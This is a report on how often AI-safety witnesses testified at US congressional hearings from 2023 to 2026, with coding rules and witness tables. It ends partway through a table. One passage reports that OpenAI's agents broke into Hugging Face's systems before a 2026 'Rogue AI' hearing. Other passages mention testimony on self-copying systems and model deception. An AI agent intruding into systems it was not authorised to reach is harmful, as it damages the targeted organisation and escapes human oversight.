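# AI Safety Witnesses at US Congressional Hearings, 2023–2026: How Often They Testified, How They Were Chosen and What Followed

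## How hearings work and who counts as a safety witness

A congressional hearing is a formal meeting at which a committee of the US Senate or House of Representatives gathers information, mostly by questioning invited witnesses. Since 2023, committees in both chambers have held hearings on artificial intelligence and heard from company executives, academics, civil rights groups, defence specialists and working musicians. A smaller set of witnesses came mainly to warn of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, irreversible loss of human control or comparable harm, through misuse or the system's own behaviour. The public record only partly shows how often these people testified, why committees invited them and what Congress did afterwards. No published count appears to cover them separately, so the answers depend on what counts as a hearing and who counts as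 a safety witness.

### From invitation to printed record

A committee's chair, a member of the majority party, decides which subjects get a hearing. Committees receive far more bills than they can study, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for members. Chairs often work closely with the ranking member, the committee's senior member from the minority party. Staff and committee leaders select the witnesses together, and the minority has some right to call its own (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

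Most witnesses submit a written statement and give a short summary of it aloud at the hearing. Senate committees generally want the statement at least a day ahead, and many ask for it 24 to 72 hours ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Few committees limit its length. Committee staff receive the full statement beforehand and often draft the members' questions, so members can ask about a written proposal even if the witness never mentioned it aloud.

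House practice is similar, but witnesses from outside government must also disclose federal grants and contracts that they or their organisations have received. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) calls this the "truth in testimony" rule. It is meant to help members weigh a witness's views. As the service described it in 2015, the rule covered only federal money, so a witness would not have had to disclose a foundation's grant to an AI safety group.

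Committee members then question the witnesses. House rules guarantee each member five minutes with each witness. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, but several of its committees have adopted one, often also five minutes. At the hearing of 25 July 2023, discussed as an example below, Senator Richard Blumenthal announced seven-minute rounds and expected several of them. Only five senators attended, and the session ran for two and a quarter hours, according to the official transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

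Members can also send written questions after the hearing (questions for the record), and committees may print the answers with the transcript. Blumenthal kept the July record open for two weeks for them. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of an open meeting within 21 business days, but the official printed volume takes longer. The volume for the July 2023 hearing is dated 2024, and AI Analytics' *GovInfo Congressional Hearings*, a technical guide to the government's hearings database, reports delays of a year or more in some cases. Anyone who counts recent witnesses from printed volumes alone will therefore count too few, but committees' web pages list witnesses sooner.

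### Hearings, briefings and roundtables

The Congressional Research Service, in *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), distinguishes four types. Committees hold legislative hearings to gather information for an existing or possible bill, and oversight hearings to review how the executive branch carries out policy. Investigative hearings usually concern alleged wrongdoing, and Senate committees hold confirmation hearings on presidential nominees. Any of these can be a field hearing, which is held away from Capitol Hill, for instance in a member's district.

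The labels are a poor guide to the purpose of AI hearings. The July 2023 hearing had "Oversight" in its title, yet Blumenthal said its goal was to prepare the ground for legislation, and most of the discussion concerned rules that did not yet exist. He also swore in the witnesses, which is rare at legislative hearings, though he described it as his committee's custom. Counting only "legislative" hearings would probably miss much of the relevant testimony, so the counts below include every type.

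The counts leave out briefings and roundtables. Members and staff learn a good deal from informal briefings, and roundtables let them talk with guests without the procedure of a hearing. A closed hearing is still a hearing, because witnesses give testimony to a committee. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) for 21 May 2025 lists a closed briefing on Yemen for the Senate Armed Services Committee separately from "open and closed hearings" of its cybersecurity subcommittee. The AI Insight Forums, nine closed-door Senate meetings on AI in autumn 2023, were not committee hearings, so the counts exclude their participants. A low count therefore doesn't show that safety researchers had little access to Congress, since a researcher could brief a dozen offices without ever testifying.

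### From hearing to law

If the chair wants a bill to advance, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members propose and vote on changes to the text. The committee can then report the bill to the full chamber by majority vote, usually with a written report. In the House, the report explains the bill's purpose, the need for it, its cost and the changes it would make to existing law (Hudiburg and Davis, *House Committee Reports*, 2022). The majority party's leaders in the House largely decide which reported bills reach the floor. In the Senate, ending debate on a bill usually takes the votes of three-fifths of senators. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president.

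Many bills do not follow this sequence. A committee may hold a hearing and do nothing more, and a bill may advance without one. No rule requires members to base legislation on testimony. Only a full committee can report a bill, so the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that heard some of the best-known AI witnesses of 2023 could write and publicize proposals but could not send them to the floor.

### Four groups of witnesses

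This report counts witness seats. A seat is one appearance by one person at one hearing, so someone who testifies at three hearings fills three seats. Senate committees can hold joint hearings with other committees of either chamber (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and this report counts each joint hearing once.

The comparison focuses on four groups of witnesses. Industry witnesses work for companies that build or sell AI, or for their trade associations. Civil rights and consumer witnesses come from organisations concerned with discrimination, privacy, fraud and similar harms. National-security witnesses come from government, the military or research institutes that study defence and foreign policy. Such institutes have long-standing ties to Congress. Experts from CSIS, a Washington think tank, take part in dozens of hearings a year across all subjects, according to its *Congressional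 Testimony* page. Safety-affiliated witnesses are those whose organisation or main work aims to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

Many witnesses fit none of the four groups and go into a remainder category. These include all five witnesses at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI and copyright on 17 May 2023, as listed by the law firm Akin Gump (2023): a copyright lawyer, a computer scientist, the president of a composers' society, a songwriter and a photographer. The category also includes academics whose work has no particular connection to any of the four groups.

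Some witnesses are harder to classify, especially those who fit two groups. Founders of AI companies have warned that the technology could lead to human extinction, while their companies compete to build it. Staff at RAND, a research organisation with a long history of defence work, and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly treat AI as a national-security subject, but some of them specialise in its most destructive uses. A former employee of an AI laboratory may have no current employer whose mission could be used to classify them. A professor who leads a safety centre may appear on a witness list only as a professor.

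### Three ways to code a safety witness

One method classifies witnesses by their employer's mission. It requires little judgement about the person, and anyone can repeat it from public documents. But a coder who relies on the official witness list can miss a witness's safety work, because job titles may omit it. For the July 2023 hearing, the list on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) page identifies Stuart Russell as a professor of computer science at Berkeley. Blumenthal added when introducing him that he directed the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Russell described his research of the past decade as work on the problem of control in written testimony that his centre published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023).

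A second method uses public statements, most obviously the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The centre, a non-profit, checked signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so the names are reliable. But a signature shows only that someone held this opinion, and the opinion was widespread. Signatories included Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief technology officer, the head of Google DeepMind and Ted Lieu, a member of the House who asked questions at the copyright hearing.

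The remaining method is to read the testimony and count anyone who discusses catastrophic risk. This comes closest to what Congress heard, but members' questions influence what witnesses discuss. In July 2023, Blumenthal's opening question to all three witnesses was about elections. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about telephone scams, Senator Marsha Blackburn about songwriters' income, and Senator Josh Hawley about Google's stake in the AI company Anthropic and the pay of contract workers in Kenya. The same witnesses could have given quite different testimony to other senators. Coding only the prepared statements reduces this problem.

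Content coding is also circular. The count is partly meant to find out whether ideas from safety organisations later appear in questions and bills. If everyone who voices those ideas counts as a safety witness, so does an executive who repeats them, and comparing the groups becomes pointless.

### Two hearings, five results

Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei testified on 25 July 2023. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, directed Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Amodei was the chief executive of Anthropic. Classified by type of employer, the panel had two academics, one company executive and no safety witness. Axios (2023) likewise previewed a hearing with Amodei "and two professors", and the headline of a press release from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal mentioned an Anthropic CEO and "academic leaders".

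All three had signed the extinction statement, so coding by signature counts all three as safety witnesses instead of none. Coding by testimony also counts all three. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Bengio asked for research on defences against "rogue AIs", and Russell for a mandatory kill switch in case systems break into other computers or copy themselves. The Center for AI Policy (2023), an advocacy group, praised the witnesses and senators in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* for discussing existential risk in substance.

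The same subcommittee heard a more mixed panel on 16 May 2023, made up of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Altman signed the extinction statement. Montgomery is not among the names at the head of the list. Marcus declined to sign and told a reporter that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. But he had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so a coder who used that letter instead would have counted him as a safety witness. The extinction statement appeared on 30 May, two weeks after the hearing, so it cannot have influenced the choice of Altman.

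The May witnesses' testimony is harder to classify. According to Akin Gump's summary, Altman proposed licences for the most capable models and suggested the ability to create novel biological agents as one possible threshold, which touches briefly on catastrophic risk. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, modelled on drug approval, and an international body for AI safety research. Whether his proposals count as safety testimony depends on how broadly the coder defines "safety". Montgomery argued for regulating particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

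| Witness | Type of employer | Safety mission of employer or centre | Signed extinction statement | Catastrophic risk in testimony | Code used below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Company | No | Yes | Briefly | Industry |
| Montgomery | Company | No | Not among leading names | No | Industry |
| Marcus | University | No | No | Unclear | Remainder |
| Amodei | Company | By its own description | Yes | Yes | Industry |
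| Bengio | University | No | Yes | Yes | Remainder (borderline) |
| Russell | University | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safety-affiliated |
| **Safety witnesses** | **0 of 6** | **2 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **1 of 6** |

Depending on the definition, the share of safety witnesses among these six people therefore ranges from zero to two thirds, or up to five sixths if Marcus's proposals count. Even filling in the mission column required judgement. Blumenthal introduced Anthropic as "an AI safety and research company", which is how it describes itself, but it also sells a chatbot.

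The counts below use a narrow rule that classifies witnesses by their organisation and main work on the date of the hearing. Current employees of companies that build AI count as industry witnesses, whatever they have signed or said, because their employers have a direct commercial interest in the rules under discussion. Staff of RAND, CSET and similar institutes count as national-security witnesses unless their main work is on catastrophic risk from AI. Former laboratory employees and academics count as safety witnesses only if they meet the same test. Someone who leads a safety centre meets it even if the official witness list omits the centre. Counts that also include company founders or signatories are labelled as wider counts.

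The rule is hardest to defend in Bengio's case. It excludes him because he led an institute for AI research in general in July 2023, although his testimony was as much about loss of control as Russell's. Including him would double the total to two of six. The choice of hearings matters nearly as much. Adding the copyright hearing of 17 May lowers the narrow share from one in six to one in eleven.

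## Witness counts in the 118th Congress, 2023–2024

The two hearings compared above were the first in a series of six called "Oversight of A.I.", which Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The series is a good place to start counting because *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) has already sorted its 21 witnesses by type of organisation. Leach analysed about 15 hours of recorded testimony to study how far the technology industry shapes the way senators think about AI, and she had no category for safety organisations. But her appendix gives every witness's name and affiliation, which is enough to recode them.

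### Six hearings, 21 witnesses

Leach labels eight of the 21 witnesses only as technology industry. Three more have that label and another: Marcus and Bengio, whom she also counts as academics, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. In total, 11 of the 21 (52%) had a current industry label, or 13 (62%) including Helen Toner and William Saunders, whom she describes as formerly in the industry. The other eight were three academics, three representatives of media companies and their trade groups, New Hampshire's secretary of state, and a Berkeley scholar who had previously worked in civil society.

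Leach puts the industry share at ten of sixteen in the body of her paper, but the labels in her appendix for the first five hearings give ten of seventeen. The figure in the body may date from an earlier draft.

The narrow rule set out earlier produces lower totals for industry:

| Group | Seats | Share | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 9 of 21 | 43% | Altman, Montgomery, Amodei, Dally, Smith, Ahmed, Colman, Gupta, Mitchell |
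| Civil rights and consumer | 1 of 21 | 5% | Harris |
| National security | 1 of 21 | 5% | Toner |
| Safety-affiliated | 1 of 21 | 5% | Russell |
| Remainder | 9 of 21 | 43% | Marcus, Bengio, Hartzog, Coffey, Jarvis, LeGeyt, Lynch, Scanlan, Saunders |

Marcus and Bengio again fall in the remainder. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, worked at CSET and therefore counts as a national-security witness. David Evan Harris, the Berkeley scholar, was also advising a Californian initiative on technology and democracy, which puts him closest to the civil rights and consumer groups. Saunders had left OpenAI, and his old job title, member of technical staff, does not show whether he worked mainly on safety, so the narrow count excludes him.

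These decisions matter a good deal because the group is so small. Adding Saunders, Toner and Bengio would raise the safety total from one seat to four (19%). Also counting Altman and Amodei, because they signed the extinction statement, would raise it to six (29%).

Under the narrow rule, industry held fewer than half of the seats, though it was easily the largest group with a shared commercial interest. Leach's statement that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" is therefore too strong when measured by seats. Industry's share varied by hearing. It held two of three seats at the first and third hearings, three of four at the hearing on election deepfakes, one of three in July 2023 and one of four at the hearing with industry insiders. It held none at the hearing on journalism, where publishers and broadcasters took three of the four seats.

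### Whose ideas did senators repeat?

Witness counts are only part of Leach's case, and probably the smaller part. She argues that industry witnesses kept repeating that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must stay ahead so that American values prevail. In her reading, each of these ideas narrows the debate. The promise of future cures makes present harms seem acceptable. Legislators who think a technology is inevitable see little point in limiting it. Presenting strict state control as the Chinese approach makes anyone who proposes it sound un-American.

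She also finds that senators repeated the promises without the caveats. In May 2023 Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not do so yet. In July Blumenthal named both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

That example fits Leach's account, since Altman spoke first, but the order of events doesn't fit in two of her other examples. She quotes William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor", but Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May, and Dally at the third, in September. She also presents Senator Chris Coons as taking up industry's argument about American values, but he too spoke in May, before Dally or Rijul Gupta, the deepfake-detection executive whose warning against the Chinese model she quotes at length. Industry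 may still have influenced the senators, since Altman and Montgomery had made related arguments at the May hearing, but the senators may equally have arrived with these ideas.

Leach grouped passages of one to six lines into themes and looked specifically for ideas that rested on industry's view of the public interest. She gives representative quotations but doesn't count how often each group of witnesses voiced each idea. Her paper is good evidence that industry-friendly ideas were common at the hearings, but weaker evidence that witnesses introduced them or that they crowded out other ideas.

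Leach quotes Russell's estimate that success in building general AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion and treats it as one more inflated promise. Russell wanted binding limits on the technology, but he shared the companies' premise that it could transform the economy. A critic who rejects that premise, as Leach does, would not regard a safety witness like Russell as a counterweight to an industry executive on the same panel.

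The July hearing was also an early sign that a favourable panel may achieve little. Bengio and Russell, who both testified, had signed the pause letter of March 2023, but Blumenthal said at the hearing that he didn't think a pause was "going to happen."

### Eight hearings in other committees

The table below adds eight hearings from six other committees, coded the same way from their witness lists, because one subcommittee with an unusually interested chair is a poor sample of Congress.

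| Hearing | Seats | Industry | Civil rights and consumer | National security | Safety-affiliated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, six hearings | 21 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Senate Homeland Security, 8 March 2023 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Senate Armed Services subcommittee, 19 April 2023 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| House Science, 22 June 2023 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
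| Senate Commerce subcommittee, 12 September 2023 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| House Science subcommittees, 18 October 2023 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| House Oversight subcommittee, 6 December 2023 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| House Oversight subcommittee, 21 March 2024 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Joint Economic Committee, 4 June 2024 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **All fourteen hearings** | **53** | **18 (34%)** | **3 (6%)** | **6 (11%)** | **1 (2%)** | **25 (47%)** |

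None of the 32 seats in the eight added hearings went to a safety-affiliated witness, so Russell is the only one in the whole sample.

Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, came closest. He is listed as a witness at three hearings held in under four months of 2023: the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on the state of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2023) and, according to its charter, the House Science Committee's June hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Safety organisations made one appearance in two years.

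Matheny told the Armed Services subcommittee that what kept him up at night was the use of AI to develop cyber and biological weapons without reliable defences against them (Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Coding by testimony would make him a safety witness, but coding by career would not, since before RAND he had worked at the National Security Council and as an assistant director of national intelligence (Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). Unlike the signatories of the pause letter, he and the other two witnesses at the April hearing advised against a pause, as Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion of Pause* reported. Moving his three seats and those of Bengio, Toner and Saunders to the safety column would raise the total from one to seven of 53 (13%). Some members of Congress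 therefore did hear about catastrophic misuse in 2023, from a witness whom committees could introduce as a defence expert.

Industry often testified through trade associations. Two of the four witnesses at the Senate Commerce hearing on transparency represented associations of technology companies (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023), as did two of the five at the House Oversight Committee hearing (*White House Policy on AI*, 2023). The Software Alliance testified at both. Because an association can represent many companies, the number of industry witnesses understates how many firms were represented.

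The remainder column is so large partly because of general policy institutes, whose staff filled eight of the 32 added seats, one fewer than industry. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) shows how this could affect testimony on catastrophic risk. The hearing examined President Biden's executive order on AI, including its requirement that developers report to the government on new systems and share test results. Safety organisations could have spoken to that requirement, but all four witnesses came from policy institutes: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and, as the minority witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution. Thierer called the order an arbitrary and excessive mandate in all but name. Within three months he testified again, before the Joint Economic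 Committee, according to the witness list in the R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth* (2024).

A hearing about risk could include no witness from a safety organisation, since "risk" covers much besides catastrophe. The House Science Committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023) lists the witnesses for its October 2023 session on "effective risk management" as an official from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an executive of Scale AI, the linguist Emily Bender and the co-head of the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

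A few of these classifications are debatable. Shahin Farshchi, a venture capitalist who testified in June 2023, counts as industry because his firm invests in technology companies. Jennifer Gaudioso counts as a national-security witness because she worked at Sandia, a nuclear-weapons laboratory, though the Joint Economic Committee hearing was about growth and government efficiency. Rumman Chowdhury testified twice as a Harvard fellow and is counted in the remainder both times, although she had also co-founded a non-profit that works on AI ethics. Classifying these witnesses differently would move a seat or two between columns but would not add a safety witness.

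The sample is also incomplete. Gary Peters, the chairman of Senate Homeland Security, described the committee's 14 September 2023 hearing as the third in a series on AI (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2023), but the table includes only the first. It also omits a House Energy and Commerce hearing from December 2023. The witnesses there were three government officials, according to the Benton Institute's *Leveraging Agency Expertise To Foster American AI Leadership And Innovation* (2023), so including it would lower the safety share slightly. The 2% figure covers only the fourteen hearings in the table. A full count could include more safety witnesses, but there would have to be quite a few more to match the number of national-security witnesses, and more still to match industry.

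### The AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought hearings were the wrong format for AI. He convened the nine Insight Forums with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists who attended. The first seven forums had 127 attendees, 13 of them from labour unions. The eighth, on "doomsday scenarios", had 17 and the ninth, on national security, had 21. The total of 165 represents slightly fewer people, since at least four are listed for two forums, including Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

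The forums widened access for some groups. Unions had about a tenth of the seats at the first seven forums and none of the 53 hearing seats counted above. Industry's share was close to its 43% at the Judiciary hearings. Miller counts 44 of the first 108 forum attendees (41%) as industry, though her category may be somewhat broader.

Safety organisations were represented mainly at the eighth forum. Among the 127 attendees at the first seven, the only clear representative of one is Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group with an interest in existential risk, is a possible second. The eighth forum added two more, Russell and Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on the control of advanced AI.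 Bengio also attended and is again a borderline case.

| Meetings | Seats | Safety-affiliated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen hearings | 53 | 1 | 2% |
| Forums one to seven | 127 | 1 | 1% |
| Forum eight, catastrophic scenarios | 17 | 2 (3 with Bengio) | 12% (18%) |
| Forum nine, national security | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| All nine forums | 165 | 3 (4 with Bengio) | 2% |

Across the whole series of forums, safety organisations were no better represented than at hearings. Microsoft sent four people, one more than all the clearly safety-affiliated groups combined.

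The eighth forum was different mainly because Schumer had chosen its subject before anyone chose the guests. "Guarding against doomsday scenarios" was among the topics he announced in June 2023, six months ahead, and it would have been odd to discuss that without the people who work on it. Few committees are in a similar position. Armed Services asks what AI can do for the Pentagon, and House Oversight asks what the White House is doing, so each can find well-qualified witnesses without considering MIRI.

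The meeting's size probably helped too. The fourteen hearings averaged fewer than four seats each, so inviting a safety researcher meant leaving out a company, a professor or a civil rights group. With 17 seats, Schumer could invite Russell and Bourgon and still have room for OpenAI, Anthropic, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AFL-CIO labour federation and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Safety researchers had a larger share of the seats at the July 2023 Judiciary hearing, where Russell and Bengio were two of the three witnesses.

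A forum seat also offered less than a hearing seat in some ways. The eighth forum lasted about two hours, which would have given each guest about seven minutes if no senator had spoken. Schumer opened it by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that artificial general intelligence turns out disastrously, and gave them at most thirty seconds to answer. Only two senators besides the hosts attended any of it. Statements are public for at least the 15 participants listed in the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but the discussion was closed, so no one can compare a senator's questions with the answers, as one can with a hearing transcript.

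The discussion is known only from people who talked to reporters afterwards. Bourgon put the probability of doom in double digits. Russell refused to give a number, saying that doom depends on decisions and is not something to forecast like the weather. Several guests said zero, and Russell noticed that they were almost exactly the people with money at stake. Others thought the forum should concentrate on discrimination and disinformation, which might themselves grow into larger dangers. Schumer said some participants were less alarmed than he had expected, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). The forum did not produce agreement with the safety researchers, and it gave their opponents the same opportunity to speak.

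The forums, where safety researchers had their best access, also had no power to amend or report a bill. Young told VentureBeat that the forums would leave the committees "in the driver's seat" on legislative outcomes. After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for those committees to step in. The hosts then wrote the policy roadmap that Schumer presented in 2024.

### Criticism of the guest lists

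Most of the criticism concerned the first forum, on 13 September 2023, which more than 65 senators attended. VentureBeat's advance list of 22 guests includes twelve current or former heads and founders of technology companies, among them Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Bill Gates. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 technology chief executives. Either count is a majority of the guests. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* said the rest of the list included only "a sliver of civil society groups", and quoted Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that companies could lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them".

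Senator Josh Hawley objected to learning from "the biggest monopolists in the world", as Fortune (2023) reported. The day before the first forum, his subcommittee had heard from Microsoft's president and Nvidia's chief scientist, but in public and with senators asking the questions. Senators could not ask questions at the forum. Warren also attacked that rule and the exclusion of the press.

Schumer said in his defence that he had assembled "a very balanced group". A week earlier, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*, he had said he was bringing together people from business, civil rights, defence, research, labour and the arts. He did not list AI safety, though it could come under research. The inclusion of unions and civil rights leaders partly supports his claim. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* welcomed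 their presence but asked for a wider range of experts and more dialogue in later sessions.

Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI at New York University and attended the fourth forum, told Miller that she had been unhappy with the balance of the first but that later ones were more diverse. Complaints continued, however. The film-maker Justine Bateman pointed out that only one of the first 43 guests was an artist, and the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI was a controversial choice for the fourth forum. Miller judged the ninth perhaps the least balanced. Its 21 guests included many from technology and defence companies, two from civil liberties organisations and one from a union.

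These critics wanted more workers, artists, civil rights groups and independent academics, and hardly any of them asked for more safety researchers. Russell came closest, but he objected to the other guests, saying he was "a little surprised" that senators discussing extreme risk had invited people with a financial interest in denying it. The usual complaint about industry dominance is therefore weak evidence about whether safety organisations had too few seats. The first forum had no safety-affiliated guests, and an organiser could have fully met Warren's objection without inviting any, by replacing half the executives with union leaders and civil rights lawyers.

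## Witness counts in the 119th Congress, 2025–2026

In January 2025 Republicans took control of the Senate and kept the House, so they chaired the committees in both chambers. Safety-affiliated witnesses nevertheless filled four of the 27 sampled seats (15%), up from one of 53 (2%) in the 118th Congress. But three of the four testified at a single hearing, on 30 September 2026, and without it the share would be one of 22 (5%).

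### Seven hearings

The table covers seven hearings between June 2025 and 1 December 2026 for which committee pages, a transcript or press reports list the witnesses. Witnesses are coded by the same narrow rule as in 2023 and 2024.

| Hearing | Seats | Industry | Civil rights and consumer | National security | Safety-affiliated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House select committee on China, 25 June 2025 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
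| Senate Commerce subcommittee, 3 March 2026 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| House select committee on China, 16 April 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| House Homeland Security subcommittee, 4 June 2026 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Senate Banking, 11 June 2026 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, 30 September 2026 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| House Science subcommittee, 1 December 2026 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
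| **All seven hearings** | **27** | **9 (33%)** | **2 (7%)** | **4 (15%)** | **4 (15%)** | **8 (30%)** |

The September hearing, "Rogue AI", took place two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) lists the five witnesses. Chris Painter is president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, and Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project. The other two were Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos.

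Kokotajlo once worked at OpenAI, as did William Saunders, who is not included in the count for the 118th Congress. Unlike Saunders, Kokotajlo had a current job that showed what his main work was. He led what he called "a small research nonprofit" that studies the path to superintelligence (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

The fourth safety-affiliated witness is Mark Beall, who testified to the House Select Committee on the CCP in June 2025. He was president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies Congress to prepare for much more powerful AI. His classification is debatable because of his earlier career. Chairman John Moolenaar introduced him as having helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and co-founded a company working on the security of frontier models, according to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).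 A coder who gave more weight to that career would class him as a national-security witness, like Jason Matheny in 2023, and the safety total would fall to three of 27 (11%).

Beall's testimony would have suited either label. He said the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one towards artificial superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems. He asked Congress for a classified testing programme to measure that risk and the risk that others would turn the systems into weapons. He also wanted deregulation, exports of American AI and a military "twice as lethal at half the cost". He testified alongside Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who counts as an industry witness.

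Counting Chris Meserole as a safety witness would raise the total to five of 27 (19%). He directs the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up to work on the safety of their most capable models. The rule counts trade associations as industry, and the forum is close enough to one. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape* lists him as a witness on 4 June 2026. He testified alongside an executive from Google, the head of a software-security start-up and the policy analyst Matthew Guariglia, who is not on the committee's list but appears in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). Counting Clark as well, because Anthropic describes itself as a safety company, would give six (22%).

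The other panels are easier to code. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists witnesses from a technology trade association, two think tanks (the Hudson Institute and the American Enterprise Institute) and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies and how their products affect the public. On 16 April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP heard from three policy institutes: the Silverado Policy Accelerator, the America First Policy Institute and the China centre at the Brookings Institution (*China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, 2026).

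At the Senate Commerce subcommittee's hearing, "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care", three of the four witnesses came from companies (Rad AI, Agility Robotics and Siemens), and the fourth was Mark Muro of Brookings. The witnesses talked mostly about hospitals, factories and robots, but a search of hearing titles for "safety" would include the hearing, and Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) called it an "AI safety hearing".

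"Industry" here still means companies that build or sell AI, so the remainder includes Dragos and Rhodium Scientific, a biotechnology company that testified on 1 December. If every company counted as industry, the group would hold 11 of the 27 seats (41%).

### Hearings missing from the table

Seven hearings are a small part of what Congress held. An online tracker called *Hearings* lists 40 committee meetings from March 2025 to May 2026, of which about 25 are hearings on AI. It includes a hearing on the stone-slab industry because the House Judiciary subcommittee that held it has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name. *Hearings* warns that its coverage is partial. It omits, for example, the China committee's June 2025 hearing and a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing on AI's cyber capabilities whose printed record is dated 25 March 2025 (Senate Armed Services Committee (2025)).

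A better search of hearing titles would still miss some testimony about AI. At a July 2026 House Intelligence Committee hearing titled "25 Years After 9/11: Confronting the Next Generation of Threats", for example, former officials said that American agencies were not keeping up with Chinese efforts to steal technology from AI laboratories (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

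For eleven more hearings, official records and press accounts name some of the panel but not all of it. They are worth a look because they include most of the committees that shape AI legislation:

| Hearing | Witnesses named |
|---|---|
| House Judiciary, spring 2025 | One from the Competitive Enterprise Institute |
| House Science subcommittee, 8 April 2025 | Adam Thierer, R Street Institute |
| Senate Commerce, 8 May 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI; Brad Smith, Microsoft |
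| House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, 21 May 2025 | Thierer |
| House Oversight, 5 June 2025 | Thierer |
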